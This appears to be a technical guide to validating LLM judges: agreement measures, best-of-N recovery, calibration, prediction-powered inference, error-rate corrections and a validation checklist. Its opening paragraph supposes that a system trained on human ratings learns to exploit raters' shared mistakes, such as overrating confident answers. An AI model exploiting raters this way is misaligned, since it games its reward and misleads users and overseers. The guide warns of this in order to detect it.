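Human ratings don't correct errors that the raters share. A system trained on earlier ratings may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, such as overrating confident answers, as chat voters may do. New raters who make the same mistake will overrate the system too. The New Hampshire essay argues that human judgement is the one safeguard that developers can't build into a system. That is true of new ratings, but detecting errors that new raters share with earlier ones takes different evidence, such as fact-checking by experts.

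## Deciding what a judge may be used for and correcting it with human labels

A high agreement figure supports some uses of a judge but not others. The table pairs five common uses with the evidence each needs.

| Use | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two systems | Pairwise accuracy on systems about as close in quality | A high correlation across very different systems |
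| Picking the best of several outputs for one input | Agreement within inputs | A pooled correlation |
| Rewarding outputs during training | Agreement within inputs, on the trained model's own outputs | Accuracy on prepared pairs |
| Deciding which outputs to publish unchecked | Correct decisions across inputs, at a cut-off fixed beforehand | Agreement within inputs |
| Reporting what share of outputs is acceptable | Calibrated scores | Any correlation or ranking accuracy |

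Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of a translation system that are probably about one point apart. Its validation data cover 20 systems, and the judge orders 175 of the 190 pairs as people do, or 92%. It agrees with people on 158 of the 160 pairs that are more than two points apart, but on only 17 of the 30 closer pairs, or 57%. The company should use the 57% figure because its two versions are also close, though that figure is uncertain with so few pairs.

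### Selecting outputs and reporting pass rates

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge with a moderate pooled correlation helps to select outputs. The data were 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from two Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the answer with the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The main result is the *recovery rate*:

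recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

If random choices average 60 points, the best answers 80 and the judge's choices 65, recovery is 25%. GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

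The correlation within requests was only 0.27. Most of the variance in both sets of scores lay between requests (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), because some requests got better answers than others from every model. Differences between answers to the same request contribute √0.26 × √0.19 × 0.27 = 0.06 to the pooled correlation of 0.47, using Robinson's formula with requests in place of systems. The other 0.41 comes from differences between requests, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same request.

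GPT-5 also gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly on 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the result. The gain also did not always carry over to choosing among four answers. The reference scores came with the data set, so the study is better evidence that the two correlations can differ than it is of how well GPT-5 serves real users.

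A judge used to report a pass rate must be *calibrated*, which means that if its scores for a group of outputs average 0.8, people should accept about 80% of them. Calibration is separate from agreement. If people accept 80% of all outputs, a judge that gives every output 0.8 is calibrated but can't rank them. A judge that ranks the same outputs perfectly but halves every score would report a pass rate of 40%. Calibration can also fail when the mix of inputs or systems changes, so a validator has to check it on the outputs whose pass rate will be published.

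### Adding a small human sample

A judge that is too biased to compare two systems on its own can still make a comparison based on human ratings more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a statistical method that combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao and colleagues use it to estimate the difference between two translation systems.

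People rate both systems' outputs on L segments, and the judge scores those segments and U others. For each segment, ΔY is the human score of system 1 minus that of system 2, and ΔF is the same difference in the judge's scores. The estimate of the true difference is

estimate = λ × (mean ΔF on the U unrated segments) + mean of (ΔY − λ × ΔF) on the L rated segments

where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the first part is the judge's own estimate, and the second corrects it by the average amount by which people and the judge differed. With λ = 0, the judge drops out and only the human ratings count.

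The judge's bias cancels. Let δ be the true human difference and m the difference that the judge would report on average, including any bias. The expected value of the estimate is

λm + (δ − λm) = δ

whatever m is. This works only if m is the same for the rated and unrated segments, so people must rate a random sample. A sample like WMT's in 2025, which favoured inputs whose translations differed most, can't correct a judge's scores on the remaining inputs.

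### Choosing the weight

Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, so the best choice is the one with the smallest variance. The variance is

λ² × (1/U + 1/L) × Var(ΔF) − (2λ/L) × Cov(ΔY, ΔF) + Var(ΔY)/L

The first term is the noise that the judge adds, and the second is the chance error that it removes. Their sum is lowest at

λ* = Cov(ΔY, ΔF) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(ΔF))

If U is much larger than L, this weight is the slope of the line that best predicts human differences from the judge's, so the judge doesn't need to use the same scale as the raters. The weight is zero if the judge's differences are uncorrelated with the human ones, and negative if the judge tends to score the worse output higher.

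In practice, the validator estimates λ from the rated segments. The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes λ is fixed in advance, so estimating λ introduces a small error, which shrinks as L grows.

### A worked case

In the example of two judges that change places, judge B has small random errors but favours system 2 by 0.3 points. System 1 is really better by 0.2 points, so B ranks them in the wrong order. Human differences on single segments have a standard deviation of 1, Var(ΔF) is 1.5 and the covariance is 1.

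Suppose people rate 100 segments and B scores 900 more. The best weight is 1 / ((1 + 100/900) × 1.5) = 0.6. On the rated segments, people put system 1 ahead by 0.29 points and B puts it ahead by 0.01. On the other 900, B puts it behind by 0.11. Then

estimate = 0.6 × (−0.11) + (0.29 − 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.22

B rated system 1 more favourably, by 0.12 points, on the 100 segments that humans rated than on the rest. This suggests that those 100 segments happened to suit system 1, so the formula lowers the human estimate of 0.29.

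| | Estimated lead of system 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, 100 segments | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.49 |
| Judge B alone, 1,000 segments | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.02 |
| Both combined | 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.34 |

B alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value of 0.2. The combined estimate is as precise as an estimate from 250 human-rated segments without a judge.

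Judge A from the same example has no bias but large random errors. With A, the 100 rated segments are only as informative as 111 rated segments would be without a judge. A was much better than B at judging these two systems without human ratings, but B is more useful once people have rated a sample.

### Results on translation data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024. They treated the average difference in human ratings over each full data set as the true value. In each of 1,000 trials per setting, they drew between 20 and 200 segments with human ratings and 800 without.

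GEMBA's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time before correction with the human sample and nearly 95% of the time after it. The corrected intervals were also narrower than those from the human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals without harming their coverage, though it narrowed them much less than the learned metric MetricX did.

The standard significance test can produce too many false positives when the human sample is very small. In simulations with 20 rated segments and two equally good systems, it reported a difference in up to 12.3% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. This test reverses the sign of both the human and the judge's differences on randomly chosen segments, then recomputes the estimate, including the weight. It assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their average.

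Both systems should also answer the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system would have at least doubled the variance of the corrected estimate on the three data sets from 2022, but would have added only 11% to 12% on the two from 2023.

### How many ratings a judge can save

With the best weight, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(ΔY)/L × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge differences for that pair of systems. If the judge scores far more segments than people rate, U/(L + U) is close to 1, and the correction reduces the variance by a share of ρ². The variance of a human-only estimate is Var(ΔY) divided by the number of ratings, so the judge saves the same share of the ratings.

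If the judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6, the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by 36%, so 320 rated segments give an estimate as precise as 500 would without it. This requires many unrated segments. With only 800, people would have to rate about 378.

The *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* (PPSR) averages this saving over all pairs of N systems:

PPSR = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ ρ_ik²

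where ρ_ik is the correlation for systems i and k. Squaring removes the sign, so PPSR gives equal credit to a judge that reliably prefers the worse output. It measures how useful the judge is alongside human ratings, and says nothing about whether anyone should trust it without them.

Gao and colleagues checked the formula by counting how many ratings each judge saved in reaching a fixed chance of detecting a difference. Across judges, the number saved correlated with PPSR at between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the data set.

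The savings were modest. The best judge's PPSR ranged from 0.093 on Chinese–English in 2022 to 0.186 on English–Chinese in 2023, so people would still have to rate 407 to 454 segments instead of 500. For BLEU, the saving never exceeded 4.3%.

This is partly because noise in the human ratings limits ρ, as it limits any correlation with human scores. If half of the variance in ΔY is rater noise, the saving can't exceed 50%.

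Newer judges may save more. The best judges in these data sets had a Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) of 0.35 to 0.60, while the leading LLM judges in WMT's 2026 round had about 0.74. But the 2026 ratings came from a different protocol, and the saving can't be calculated directly from the PDP.

### The best judges for corrected comparisons

PPSR and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) are both meant for comparing systems, but they can rank judges very differently. The table gives examples from the six data sets, with ranks in brackets.

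| | SPA | PDP | PPSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 (31 judges): COMET-20 | 0.848 (1) | 0.342 (10) | 0.091 (10) |
| English–German 2022: MetricX-XL | 0.819 (6) | 0.436 (2) | 0.155 (1) |
| Japanese–English 2023 (35 judges): GEMBA-MQM | 0.945 (3) | 0.285 (13) | 0.062 (16) |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024 (25 judges): MetricX-24 | 0.890 (11) | 0.362 (1) | 0.124 (1) |
| Czech–Ukrainian 2024: BLEU | 0.892 (10) | 0.209 (20) | 0.043 (20) |

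On Czech–Ukrainian, BLEU and MetricX-24 look equally good on SPA, but MetricX-24 saves almost three times as many human ratings. The ranking of judges by PPSR is much closer to the ranking by PDP, a segment-level measure, than to the ranking by SPA. So the best judges for comparing systems with a human sample are the ones that do well on single outputs.

The correction removes any constant bias for or against a system, so the judge helps only to the extent that it predicts on which segments one system beats the other, and by how much. SPA penalises a judge for bias that the correction would remove. It also rewards a judge for putting the systems' averages in the right order, which the human sample already helps establish.

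PDP is still an imperfect substitute for PPSR. It combines all pairs of systems in one correlation, so a judge's PDP is higher if it rates the better systems higher on average. PPSR computes a separate correlation for each pair, which leaves out the average gap between the two systems. Someone who wants to compare two particular systems should compute ρ² for that pair.

The rankings don't always differ so much. On Chinese–English in 2022, the judge with the highest PPSR ranked third on SPA. If no humans will rate the new systems, PPSR is the wrong measure for choosing a judge, because the judge's bias will go uncorrected.

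### When correction can save at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such correction can save. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The human and judge scores are both yes or no.
- The goal is to estimate one system's average score.
- People rate a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and makes no use of what the inputs contain.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system itself is right.

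Under these assumptions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each human label, however many outputs it scores.

High agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge will save any labels. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and it saves 44% of the labels. If it instead accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the saving falls to 20%. If it accepts every answer, it still agrees with people on 90% of them but saves no labels.

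The limit weakens when the judge is better than the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 75%. Checking can also be easier than answering, for example when the judge has a reliable answer key.

In tests on the question set MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge's yes-or-no verdicts nearly always made each label as useful as fewer than two labels without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability that the judge gave to an answer, instead of a verdict, reduced the number of labels needed further, but the reduction still did not exceed a factor of two for systems stronger than the judge.

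WMT's data don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Translation scores are graded, the goal is to estimate the difference between two systems, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a judge to be "less accurate" than a translation system. The savings of 9% to 19% are well below the theorem's 50% limit, so they are consistent with it but don't test it. The savings were this small because the judges correlated only weakly with the differences in human scores.

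Part of that weakness comes from comparing two systems instead of scoring one. Averaged over judges and pairs of systems on Chinese–English, the correlation was 0.34 for single systems' scores and 0.17 for differences between two systems' scores. A judge can partly predict which sentences are hard to translate, and taking the difference removes that advantage. Comparing the systems on the same inputs is still better, because it also removes the effect of input difficulty from the human ratings.

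A judge that saves 15% of the human ratings may still be worth using, since its scores cost little. But a team that would otherwise need 1,000 ratings would still need 850, so it couldn't make do with fifty.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts with known error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses the judge's error rates. Let θ be the true share of right answers, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is

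p = tθ + f(1 − θ)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and passes 72% of a system's answers, the corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%. The validator estimates the judge's two acceptance rates from answers that people have marked right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the marking between right and wrong answers so that the confidence interval around the corrected estimate is as short as possible.

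If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, one set of human labels can correct the scores of many systems, whereas PPI needs new labels for each. But the formula divides by t − f, which is small for a weak judge, so errors are magnified. If t − f is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the corrected figure by ten percentage points.

Using the same judge error rates for different systems can also reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen (t − f = 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09).

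| | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the judge's mistake much worse. Estimating the rates separately avoided a confident error, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. This comparison shows that a correction can't be relied on to fix the result when the judge is this poor. It isn't enough to show a flaw in PPI, because an unbiased method can still miss on a particular sample.

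### A validation procedure

1. **State the decision.** Write down what the judge will be used to decide, on which inputs and systems, and the smallest difference that would matter.

2. **Collect human ratings.** Draw inputs at random from those the judge will face, and have the same raters score every system on each input where possible. Choose raters whose judgement should count for this decision. Get at least three ratings on some outputs to estimate the ceiling. A second judge is no substitute for this step, since two judges can share a mistake, as Han and Kim found.

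3. **Set ratings aside.** Use one part of the data to choose the judge, its prompt and any threshold or cut-off. Use the rest only to test the result.

4. **Measure agreement for the intended use.** To compare systems, compute accuracy by size of gap. To select outputs, compute agreement within inputs, the share of ties and the recovery rate. To publish a pass rate, compare the judge's pass rate with the human one for each system.

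5. **Compare with simple baselines.** Useful ones are a judge that sees only the input, one that calls every pair a tie, and an older metric such as chrF. Put the ceiling beside the judge's score.

6. **Look for system bias.** Plot the judge's averages against the human ones, and repeat the ranking of judges with each system left out. If developers used the judge to build or tune a system, get new human ratings of that system.

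7. **Decide how many ratings a correction needs.** Suppose a difference of 0.2 points matters and differences on single segments have a standard deviation of 1. People alone would have to rate about 196 segments to detect it 80% of the time. If ρ² is 0.15 in a pilot sample and unrated segments are plentiful, a corrected comparison needs about 167. Use a permutation test if the human sample is small.

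8. **Report enough for others to check the result.** Include the following:
   - the judge's exact version and prompt, and how many times it ran on each output
   - who the raters were, how many rated each output and how well they agreed
   - the number of systems and inputs, and how the inputs were chosen
   - the level, grouping and treatment of ties behind every agreement figure
   - confidence intervals, and whether they apply to new inputs, new systems or both
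   - whether the final scores are raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method and with how many human labels
   - for yes-or-no judges, the error rates for each system separately

9. **Repeat the test when something changes.** A new judge version, prompt, type of input or generation of systems can each change the judge's errors. A small random sample of new outputs, rated by people at regular intervals, will show whether the earlier figures still hold.
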